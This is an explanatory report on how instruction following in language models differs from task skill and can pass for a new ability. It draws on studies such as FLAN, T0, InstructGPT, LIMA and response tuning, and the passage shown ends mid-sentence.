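# Instruction following in language models: how it differs from task skill and how it can pass for a new ability

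## What instruction following is and how it can be mistaken for a new ability

Instruction following in a language model means doing what the prompt asks, in the way it asks, whatever the task. Task skill is how well the model performs a particular task once it has identified what the user wants. A model may be able to translate a sentence or add two numbers and still produce something else when a user asks for the translation or the sum. Most tests of language models are written requests, so a test score depends on both instruction following and task skill, and a higher score does not by itself show which has improved.

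The gap comes from how developers train these systems. A base model is a language model trained only to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Suppose a user types "Write me a recipe for lentil soup." A base model may supply the recipe. It may also continue with "Write me a recipe for tomato soup. Write me a recipe for bread without an oven", because many web pages list similar requests one after another. That continuation is a good prediction but a useless answer, and it is almost no evidence of whether the model could have produced a decent soup recipe.

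Something like this happened with GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020 and which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, when prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well begin writing similar phrases. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described GPT-3 responding to the same request by turning to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. He said GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

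A user can avoid the problem without further training by wording the prompt so that the answer is its natural continuation. For example, Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) suggests replacing a request for a Swahili translation with an unfinished sentence that begins "The Swahili translation of". The user can also include a few solved examples in the prompt, such as two requests for soup, each followed by a recipe, before the request for lentil soup. A test that does this is called few-shot, while a zero-shot test describes the task but gives no solved examples. In-context learning is the researchers' term for a model performing a task by generalizing from the examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

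These terms became common largely through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The paper leaves open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or only recognizes one it met in training. It also describes zero-shot tests as sometimes "unfairly hard", even for people: someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200m dash may not know which columns to include. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Solved examples of other trivia questions don't contain the answers to the new ones, so most of the seven-point gain probably came from showing GPT-3 what sort of answer to give.

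Instruction tuning builds the fix into the model by training a base model further on pairs of an instruction and a suitable response, so that a recipe becomes the likely continuation of a request for one. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) did this with more than 60 existing datasets in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded kind more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-3 was tuned to make InstructGPT. The model was first trained on answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked the model's own answers, and a second model trained on those rankings supplied the reward. In a more recent variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards,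 a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem. This report calls any model that has had instruction tuning an instruction-tuned model, with or without the later reinforcement learning.

The distinction between base and tuned models has become somewhat less clear. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that since late 2023 some developers have mixed instruction data into pretraining, so a recent "base" model may already have been trained on many examples of answering questions.

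### Emergent abilities

The confusion between following instructions and having a skill matters most in arguments about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, which by the paper's account means that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend of the smaller models. On a graph of performance against scale, the score stays near chance until the models reach some threshold size, then rises well above chance. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters.

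This is the definition researchers use most, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025). The survey also covers a stricter proposal from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, under which a jump in scores is not enough and researchers must find a compact internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the definition alongside a separate dispute about whether the suddenness comes from the choice of metric.

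Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability applies to whatever a test measures. They list instruction following as an emergent ability that appears at 68 billion parameters, though they add that other researchers had induced it in smaller models of a different design. They also stress that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of that ability. If instruction following appears at a certain size, scores on every test that relies on it can jump at that size too, whether or not the skill under test has changed.

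### A simple model of a test score

A little arithmetic makes the worry concrete. Write the score as

A = c·s + (1 − c)·g

where c is the chance that the model takes the prompt as intended and answers in a form that the scorer can read, s is the model's accuracy when it does, and g is its score otherwise.

Suppose a small model and a large model are equally good at arithmetic. On a test, both get 80% of the questions right when they take the prompt as intended (s = 0.80) and none right when they don't (g = 0). The small model takes the prompt as intended 5% of the time (c = 0.05), and the large model does so 95% of the time (c = 0.95).

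- Small model: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.04
- Large model: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.76

Both models have the same skill at arithmetic, but on a graph the ability seems to appear suddenly. On a four-option multiple-choice test, where a stray answer might still be right a quarter of the time (g = 0.25), the scores would be about 0.28 and 0.77. The first is near chance and the second is far above it, which is the pattern Wei and colleagues describe.

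The two scores are equally consistent with the opposite explanation, in which the large model can do something that the small one can't. If c is 0.95 for both models, g is 0 again, and s rises from about 0.04 to 0.80, the scores are still 0.04 and 0.76.

All of these numbers are made up, and the formula is an illustration. The quantities c and s need not be independent. Larger models usually have more of both, and training that improves one may improve the other. Also, s measures accuracy only on the prompts that the model interpreted as intended, and those may be the easy ones. A small model that responds properly only to sums laid out like a school worksheet could get 80% of those right but do much worse on the rest, if it could be made to attempt them. It is also hard to separate c and s in a real system. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current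 tests of complex instruction following offer few ways to tell whether a model misread the intent or lacked the knowledge.

Still, the formula helps distinguish three ways instruction following can pass for a new ability, each of which requires a different check.

### An old skill becomes reachable

Sometimes c rises while s stays the same. The base model already had the soup recipe, and after tuning it gives the recipe when asked. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as one way to think about InstructGPT, with tuning that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts. OpenAI's reason is that the tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which limits how much new it could teach. That makes the idea plausible, but a small amount of training could still teach a small skill.

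A better check is to go back to the smaller or untuned model and measure the same skill with a less demanding test. Hu and Frank (2024) did this in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, using the idea from developmental psychology that children often fail a test for reasons other than lacking the capacity under study. For example, infants of six to nine months will look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say it. They treat a model's performance as a combination of its underlying knowledge and its ability to interpret and perform the task, which is close to the split between s and c.

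The researchers tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one comparison, the demanding method asked the model which word was most likely to come next in a passage, while the undemanding method directly measured the probability the model gave to the right word. In the others, the demanding methods asked the model to judge grammar or produce an answer, while the undemanding ones, respectively, compared the probabilities of two sentences or had the model choose between fixed options. The undemanding methods generally gave better results, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. However, the gap stayed fairly flat in most of the tests of one family, Pythia, and the effect of size was statistically significant in only three of the four domains. The pattern also appeared within a single model, OLMo 7B, where the undemanding method revealed the ability earlier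 in training on the two tasks the researchers tracked.

Another way to lower the demands is to train models briefly on the form of the task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Before the extra training, scores began to rise above chance at roughly the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After training on 64,000 examples, the rise began at the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which is about seventeen times smaller. The examples came from other multiple-choice tests, so the models can't have learned much of the history and law that MMLU covers from them. The same study found a similar shift on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but there the extra training consisted of worked mathematics, so it is harder to rule out that the models learned some mathematics from it.

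A third option is to draw many answers from the untuned model instead of one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) takes 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. With 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. A single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time, so what training changed was mostly how often a good solution came out. (Some of those successes may be bad reasoning that happened to land on the right number.)

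If training had added a new skill, the earlier model would fail under every one of these gentler methods and the later one would succeed. The earlier model's failure is never quite conclusive, since somebody may yet think of a gentler method. But gains in skill do seem to occur. In the same work, 2,000 further steps of training raised accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408 under the more lenient of two scoring rules, a gain that tidier formatting would not easily explain. How much reinforcement learning generally improves skill, and how much it improves instruction following, is "still debated" (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026).

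### The format of the answer earns points

A model with no knowledge of a subject scores zero on a four-option test if it rambles. If it has learned to answer with a single letter, it scores about 25% by guessing, even though it has gained no knowledge of the subject. A milder version of this problem occurs when a model gives a correct answer that the scoring program can't read.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured the milder version by testing models on other subjects before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On one question, the original model ended by stating in plain text that the correct answer was B, 5 m/s. The trained model also answered B, but put it inside the marked box that mathematics training rewards. A scoring program that reads only the box marks the first answer wrong and the second right. Under that program, scores on 500 science questions rose by 30.6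 points after training. When Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer in either place, the gain fell to 9.8 points.

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics disappeared in this way. Because Lyu had written the second scoring program, other language models also read a sample of the responses independently, which gave a figure of 77%. The share was still 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for the box, because the original models often did not use it, so the result is partly about instruction following. In a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, however, the original model used the box when asked, and almost none of the gain came from format. Lyu also generated new outputs and did not reproduce the developers' published scores, so the 82% figure can't be used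 to adjust those scores.

A real gain in skill should survive both re-scoring the stored outputs, which takes little work, and changing how the test asks its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models from after November 2023 beat older ones on MMLU by about seven points for the same training compute. When they removed the lettered options and checked which answer text each model assigned the highest probability, the advantage nearly disappeared. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions, but there was little sign that they knew more.

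Points gained from better formatting can be hard to distinguish from points gained from unlocked skills. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded a model for any answer the checking program could read, right or wrong. Scores on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, improved by about 29%. Since those problems have no options to guess from, the model must already have been able to solve many of the ones it gained, but had either written the answers in a form the program couldn't read or not reached an answer. Rewarding correct answers raised scores more, so readability alone doesn't explain that larger gain.

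This kind of error could affect a fair number of benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 21.1% require specific output formats, which can themselves be hard to produce. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

### The prompt asked for the behaviour

The remaining mistake is to misread why a model did something. Suppose the prompt reads "Write me a recipe for lentil soup and point out anything that could go wrong", and the model warns that the lentils may stick to the pot. The model is following the instruction, but someone who sees only the answer could conclude that it has begun to check its own recipes. That person would be mistaking a high c in the formula for a new habit.

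We can check for this by removing the request and seeing whether the behaviour stays. Ouyang and colleagues report a result of each kind. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt included an instruction to be safe and respectful, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. The tuning had therefore made the model better at being respectful when told to be, but not more respectful by default. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, the tuned models gave truthful and informative answers somewhat more often than GPT-3 without being told to be truthful, except for the smallest model, which did slightly worse. This is good evidence that the tuning changed the default. Whether GPT-3 already had the facts is a separate question, and answering it would require the gentler methods that Hu and Frank used.

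Removing the request is also harder than it sounds, because the user may not see the whole prompt. One of Lyu's two prompts left out the request for the answer box. But for two of the model pairs, the request was still in the default system message, a standing instruction that the software places before the user's text.

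## Training experiments with tasks described in words

Researchers can find out what instruction tuning adds by tuning a model on several types of task and then testing it on another type. Wei and colleagues did this in 2021 with a model called FLAN. They sorted 62 existing datasets, each a collection of inputs with correct outputs, into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are requests with gaps for the data. A translation template might read "Please translate this sentence to French:", followed by the sentence. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive.

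For each test, the researchers held out a whole cluster. To test natural language inference, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, they tuned the base model without any inference datasets. For example, if the dog is asleep in the garden, then the dog is outside. They also left out the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is a similar task. To test translation, they tuned the base model again without any translation datasets. FLAN is a set of models, each tuned with different datasets left out. This is stricter than holding out a single dataset, because a model tuned on one collection of film reviews has already practised the task in the next.

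The base model had 137 billion parameters and was pretrained on text containing 2.49 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens in total.

With no solved examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although GPT-3 is larger. That count is slightly flattering, because for each dataset it uses the template that did best on a separate development set. GPT-3 also had different pretraining, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with tuning. It is more informative to compare FLAN with its own base model on held-out tasks:

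| Test | Base model, no examples | Base model, with solved examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 (5 examples) | 92.6 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 (10 examples) | 55.0 |
| French to English translation | 7.2 | 34.7 (5 examples) | 35.5 |
| English to Romanian translation | 3.5 | 22.9 (5 examples) | 16.7 |
| Difficult inference problems (ANLI, first round) | 39.6 | 39.0 (5 examples) | 47.7 |

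The translation scores are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates.

On film reviews, trivia and translation from French, a few solved examples brought the base model to about the score that FLAN reached without any. Five examples can't teach a model French, so the base model could evidently translate already, and tuning mostly got it to do so on request. In the terms of the earlier formula, c rose and s may have hardly changed. The same seems partly true of translation from English to Romanian. On the inference problems, however, examples did nothing for the base model, while tuning added eight points. That could be a real gain in skill, or five examples could be a poor way to explain a subtle task.

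The base model's scores without examples may also be lower than they could have been, because Wei and colleagues used the prompts that OpenAI had written for GPT-3 and did not look for better ones.

### What the tuning has to contain

The researchers then changed the procedure one part at a time to see which parts mattered. They held out inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (factual questions with no passage to consult), and tuned the model on one to seven of the remaining clusters. The average score on the held-out clusters rose as they added tuning clusters and had not levelled off at seven, although sentiment analysis contributed very little. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one also improved performance, by almost 10% on average. Using more templates per dataset made hardly any difference. This surprised the researchers, who had written ten for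 each dataset to stop the model from depending on one wording.

To test whether FLAN's results came only from practice on many tasks, Wei and colleagues tuned two versions of the same base model without instructions. One was trained on only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." The other was trained with a label before each input naming the task and dataset. On four held-out clusters, FLAN averaged 55.2. The version tuned on only inputs and outputs averaged 37.3 when given FLAN's instructions at test time. The version tuned with labels averaged 46.6 when given instructions and 47.0 when given labels.

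The gap was widest in closed-book question answering, where FLAN scored 56.6 and the version without labels or instructions scored 25.5. Inference was an exception. The version tuned and tested on labels scored 60.2 there against FLAN's 56.2, largely because of one dataset with only 56 questions.

Part of this gap must come from unfamiliarity, because a model tuned on bare pairs of sentences is not given a full written request until the test. But this is nearly the same as the main point, that practice at the tasks did not by itself make the model good at responding to descriptions of new ones.

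Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, found a similar pattern in a much smaller model. They collected 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors, each with a written definition (57 words on average), and tuned versions of T5, a Google model. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. When the prompt gave only a definition, a 3-billion-parameter T5 tuned on definitions scored 45.0 on held-out tasks, and the same model tuned on task names scored 33.3. Tuned on pairs of solved examples, it scored 22.4 with definition-only prompts but 49.3 when the prompt contained two examples instead. So a model can become quite good at learning a new task from examples while remaining poor at learning one from a description. Models tuned on both kinds of prompt did well with both.

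These experiments don't show that the models use the meaning of the instructions the way a person would. Later researchers tuned models on responses alone, or on altered instructions, and their results complicate that interpretation.

### Tasks that need no instruction

If tuning mainly helps a model take a request as intended, it should do little where the base model already does so. In some commonsense tasks, the model chooses an ending for an unfinished passage, which is very close to what a base model does in pretraining. FLAN, the tuned model, beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense reasoning and pronoun resolution tasks, many of which have this form. On HellaSwag, one of the passage-ending tasks, the score fell from 57.0% to 56.4% after tuning.

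One of the three exceptions is hard to explain by instruction following alone. On StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, tuning raised the score from 79.5% to 92.2%, well above the 83.7% that the base model reached with ten solved examples. FLAN's prompts for such tasks listed the possible answers, and seeing the endings side by side may have helped. The model may also have become better at judging stories.

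An instruction can even lower a model's score. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, ran an experiment much like FLAN's at about the same time, with a tuned version of T5 called T0. On HellaSwag, T0's median score over several wordings of the request was 33.65%, when guessing would give 25%. When the researchers removed the instructions and left only the passage to complete, the score rose to 57.93%. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so T0's ability to recognise a sensible ending can't have changed, and anyone who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated it. On Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, removing the instructions made no substantial difference, so the instructions don't explain every weak result.

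### Whether a small model can learn to follow instructions

Wei and colleagues repeated the FLAN tuning on models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning substantially raised the two largest models' scores on held-out tasks but lowered the scores of the three smallest.

This looks like a textbook emergent ability, and 68 billion is the size that the 2022 list of emergent abilities gives for instruction following. (The experiment had no model between 8 and 68 billion, so the change could have come anywhere in that range.)

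Wei and colleagues offered limited capacity as one potential explanation but did not test it. Learning the roughly forty tasks in the tuning data may use up a small model's capacity and leave it worse at other tasks, while a large model would have capacity left to learn how to follow instructions in general. They also knew of a contrary result. Other researchers had tuned a model of only 140 million parameters on instructions with solved examples, and its few-shot performance on unseen tasks had improved.

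Later work cast doubt on whether the threshold applies to language models in general. Sanh and colleagues found that tuning improved a 3-billion-parameter version of their model, T0, although it had harmed an 8-billion-parameter model in the FLAN experiment. The 11-billion-parameter T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, and it beat its own base model on all the held-out tasks in the main comparison.

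Sanh and colleagues gave two possible reasons for the disagreement. First, T5 was pretrained to fill in missing pieces of text and only later to continue it, and its architecture has separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. Second, the T0 prompts were more varied. Thirty-six contributors wrote them and were encouraged to be creative. In one prompt, the user is an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether two questions are similar enough to merge. This variety could also explain why extra prompts for each dataset helped T0 but not FLAN. Sanh and colleagues tested neither reason, and no experiment decides between their explanations and the one from the FLAN paper.

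Wang and colleagues included even smaller models. They tuned five sizes of T5 and found that scores on held-out tasks rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, with no sign of a threshold. After tuning on 757 tasks, T5-large scored 48.0, compared with 45.0 for untuned GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. The untuned 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 30.2. The prompts contained a definition and two solved examples, so the test was not zero-shot. The researchers also didn't report an untuned score for every size, so their curve can't show how much tuning helped each model.

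The number of tasks mattered here as well. T5-large tuned on 757 tasks did about as well as the 3-billion-parameter T5 tuned on 128. The number of examples per task mattered much less, and the benefit levelled off at 64 examples.

#### A check on the capacity explanation

In 2022, Chung and colleagues at Google extended the FLAN data to 1,836 tasks and used them to tune T5 and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, producing Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. According to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of model families, Flan-T5 comes in five sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. *The Flan Collection* (2023), a companion study by Longpre, Hou and colleagues, contains much of the public detail about the data and includes an experiment relevant to the capacity explanation.

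Longpre and colleagues tuned all five sizes of T5 on random selections of tasks, from 8 up to the whole collection, and tested them on MMLU, which they had kept out of tuning. Scores kept rising with the number of tasks at every size except the smallest, and the 250-million-parameter model was still improving at 1,836 tasks. If forty tasks could use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,836 should have been far too many for one with 250 million.

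The comparison is imperfect because T5 differs from FLAN's base model, and because this experiment compares tuned models only with one another, so it doesn't show how an untuned T5 would have done. On tasks that were in the tuning data, small models' scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, while larger models' scores peaked later and declined less. Capacity therefore seems to limit how many tasks a small model can do well at once, but there is little sign that it stops a small model from learning to follow instructions for new tasks.

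I take the FLAN threshold, then, to be a fact about one combination of model, data and prompts.

 A graph of FLAN's scores against size would show instruction following appearing suddenly, and a graph of tuned T5 models would not.

### From dataset tasks to users' requests

Learning to follow one style of instruction does not always carry over to another. T0 scored 32.3 on Wang and colleagues' held-out tasks, barely above the 30.2 of the untuned T5. They suspected this was because T0 had trained on prompts very different in style from their long definitions. Longpre and colleagues saw a similar effect with solved examples. Their 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 50.3% on MMLU without examples and 52.4% with them. When they removed few-shot prompts from the tuning data, it scored 47.3% without examples and 38.7% with them. Solved examples normally help, but they lowered this version's score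 by almost nine points, presumably because it had never seen a prompt laid out that way during tuning.

Academic datasets also poorly represent what people want from a language model. Ouyang and colleagues had access to OpenAI's record of its customers' prompts, of which about 18% were classification and question answering and about 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming. They tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from the FLAN data and another on roughly a million from the T0 data, then compared both with InstructGPT on customers' requests. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time against the FLAN version and 79% against the T0 version. Both versions did about as well as an untuned GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, but worse than GPT-3 tuned only on contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts, which was the first stage of making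 InstructGPT.

In the best-known result from that work, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Across the model sizes, InstructGPT more often attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. Raters reward that, so their preference doesn't show that the small model had more knowledge or skill. The reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing some pretraining text back into the tuning, and the raters' preferences hardly changed, so preference and task scores can evidently change independently.

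A better prompt narrowed the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prefix with solved examples to get it to follow instructions. The prefix came from a small competition in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good one. The remaining preference could reflect skill, but it could equally reflect differences in tone, length or reliability that an hour of prompt writing is unlikely to remove.

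The test prompts were also unfair to GPT-3, because they came from people who were already using early InstructGPT models and wrote with those models in mind. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were much the same. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

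InstructGPT could also summarize code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, though such requests were very rare in its tuning data. GPT-3 could do these things too but needed more careful prompting. This comparison is one of the most direct descriptions in the early papers of an existing skill becoming easier to use.

### Abilities that grow at different rates

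Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *Dynamics of Instruction Tuning* that a model's abilities don't all improve at roughly the same pace during tuning, as one might expect if tuning only taught the model to follow instructions. They assembled Chinese data for ten abilities, including biology, history, code generation, creative writing, logical reasoning and ethics. They then tuned models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on between 1 and 1,000 examples per ability, saving nearly 500 versions along the way.

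The researchers automatically checked answers to questions that had one right answer. For open-ended questions, they took a good answer and made corrupted copies. Some had small errors in numbers or terms, and others were well written but ignored the instruction. The model earned a point if it gave the good answer a higher probability than every corrupted copy. This avoids grading free text, but it tests whether a model can recognise a good answer, not whether it would write one.

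Biology, history and code generation improved with both more data and larger models. Creative writing improved quickly and then levelled off. Ethics and role-play barely improved whatever the researchers changed. Abilities that gained little from training on the others and were harder for the model to predict tended to benefit more from a larger model.

These differences are consistent with scores that reflect both instruction following and skill. Creative writing may level off early because the model needs only a few examples to see what the user wants. Biology may keep improving because the model learns some biology from the examples, or because a larger model learned more of it in pretraining. The flat results are harder to interpret, since an insensitive test can hide improvement. Each ability also had only 100 test questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points,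 and small differences between the curves mean little.

Song and colleagues also tested three subjects absent from the tuning data, such as the qualifying exam for physicians. Scores rose on these too, again at different rates. A model can't have learned much medicine from examples of role-play and history, so they read this as support for the idea that tuning connects knowledge from pretraining to a suitable form of output. Each subject had only 40 questions, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

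The researchers used the growth rates to adjust the mix of training data. They cut ethics and role-play to 64 examples each, left creative writing unchanged, and gave the space to other abilities, keeping the total at 10,000 examples. After five passes through the data, the new mix raised the 7-billion-parameter model's zero-shot score on AGIEval, a collection of human exams, from 31.59 to 35.82. After fifteen passes, it raised the score only from 34.76 to 35.18. The later version of the study, *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, extends the work to two newer model families, Qwen1.5 and Baichuan2.

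### How developers tune open models now

FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT have been superseded, but their methods are still used as stages in a longer training process. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, gives the usual order as instruction tuning, then training on people's preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The book's own experiments start from models that already follow instructions and focus on the last stage.

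*WildTrace* (2026) describes direct preference optimization as the typical method for the preference stage. This method trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, without the separate reward model that InstructGPT needed. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) traces the instruction-tuning stage back to FLAN, T0 and the Flan Collection, and says the stage is meant to improve both instruction following and specific task capabilities. A developer who wants a useful model has no reason to separate the two, but combining them makes it harder to tell which one raised a score.

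*Instella* (2025) describes a fully open model with 3 billion parameters. Its developers tuned it for three passes over 2.3 million pairs of instructions and responses, then used direct preference optimization. The pairs came from several collections, including mathematics problems, a set for precise instruction following and the auxiliary training questions that accompany MMLU. In FLAN, a test counted as held out only if the tuning data contained nothing of its type. By that standard, MMLU is not a held-out test for Instella, and a higher MMLU score after tuning could come from better instruction following, more knowledge or practice at multiple-choice exams.

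Some recent training separates instruction following from task skill more cleanly. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) describes a method that adds a constraint to an ordinary request, such as a word limit, that a program can check. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the training favours those that earn more reward than the rest of the group. The reward is a weighted sum of the constraints an answer satisfies and does not depend on whether the answer is otherwise correct, so a wrong answer of the right length earns as much as a correct answer of that length. The method works on both base and tuned models, and a run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight processors. The paper also adapts FLAN's idea of a held-out test. The new constraints written for training are separate from those in IFBench, its test set, so a model can't do well on IFBench just by memorizing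 the constraints it practised.

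## How little training is needed

FLAN's developers tuned it on about 246 million tokens, and the first stage of making InstructGPT used contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. If tuning mostly gets a base model to use skills it already has, far less should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* by tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. They used no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the pairs came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant.

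People then compared answers to 300 test prompts. In 65% of cases, they judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Against GPT-4, the figure was 43%. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, the base model can already write in many styles, and tuning picks out the style of a helpful assistant. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model well.

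*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes URIAL, a method that requires no tuning. It puts a carefully written system prompt and as few as three fixed examples before the user's request. In the paper's own evaluation, two strong base models prompted this way did better than their tuned versions.

LIMA and URIAL both still show the model requests together with suitable answers. The next experiments took away even that.

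### Tuning on answers without the requests

In ordinary instruction tuning, the developer adjusts the model's weights θ to minimize

−(1/k) · Σ log p_θ(response_i | instruction_i)

where k is the number of examples and p_θ is the probability that the model gives to a response after reading its instruction. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, replaced the instruction with an empty string:

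−(1/k) · Σ log p_θ(response_i | empty string)

They call this response tuning. The model trains on a recipe for tiramisu, for example, but never sees the request for it. This training can teach the model what good answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt says he expected a "nonsense model". He ran the experiment as part of another project, to make sure that it didn't work.

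The researchers used the LIMA data (1,030 examples in their version) and two base models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. They compared each response-tuned model with a copy of the same base model given ordinary instruction tuning on the same data. They made the comparison with AlpacaEval, in which another language model reads two answers to a request and picks the better one, with a correction for answer length. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

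The untuned Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of its comparisons, and the response-tuned version won 43.3%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 4.7% and 43.7%. Including the instructions in the tuning data therefore helped a little, but most of the improvement came without them.

Two details of the set-up could have indirectly revealed the link between request and answer, so Hewitt and colleagues tested both. Some training answers begin by restating the request, as in "Here are some common concerns about using tree planting projects". The researchers used GPT-4 to find 99 such answers and rewrite them without the restatement. The win rate for OLMo-7B stayed about the same, at 43.3%, although it varied more from run to run. The training text also contains markers that label the user's and the assistant's turns, and a base model might recognize those words from conversations on the web. When the researchers replaced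 them with the meaningless labels A and B, response-tuned Llama-2-7B still won 41.8% of the time.

These results seem to contradict a FLAN experiment in which a model tuned on inputs and outputs without instructions did much worse than FLAN. Two differences might explain this, though neither paper tests them. The model in the FLAN experiment learned to guess the task from the input, which is unreliable when the same sentence could be there for translation or for classification. A response-tuned model gets no input during tuning, so it can't learn to do this. Also, many of FLAN's training outputs were single words or labels, while LIMA's are long and conversational, which is closer to what AlpacaEval rewards.

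### Where the link comes from

If response tuning doesn't teach a model which answer goes with which request, the base model must already have some version of that link. Why, then, doesn't it answer requests before tuning?

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model may give the right answer a higher probability than other answers, but give text that isn't an answer a higher probability still. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after the request for a lentil soup recipe, the base model gives a good recipe a probability of one in a million, a good explanation of the moon landing one in a billion, and a second request, for tomato soup, one in a thousand. The model therefore writes the second request. If response tuning then makes every text that looks like a good answer 100,000 times more likely, the recipe rises to one in ten and the moon landing explanation to one in ten thousand, while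 the second request stays at one in a thousand. The model now writes the recipe, although nothing in its tuning connected recipes with requests for them.

The researchers tested the first half of this idea directly. They took pairs of instructions from another dataset, Alpaca, and checked how often a model satisfied

p_θ(response | instruction) > p_θ(response′ | instruction)

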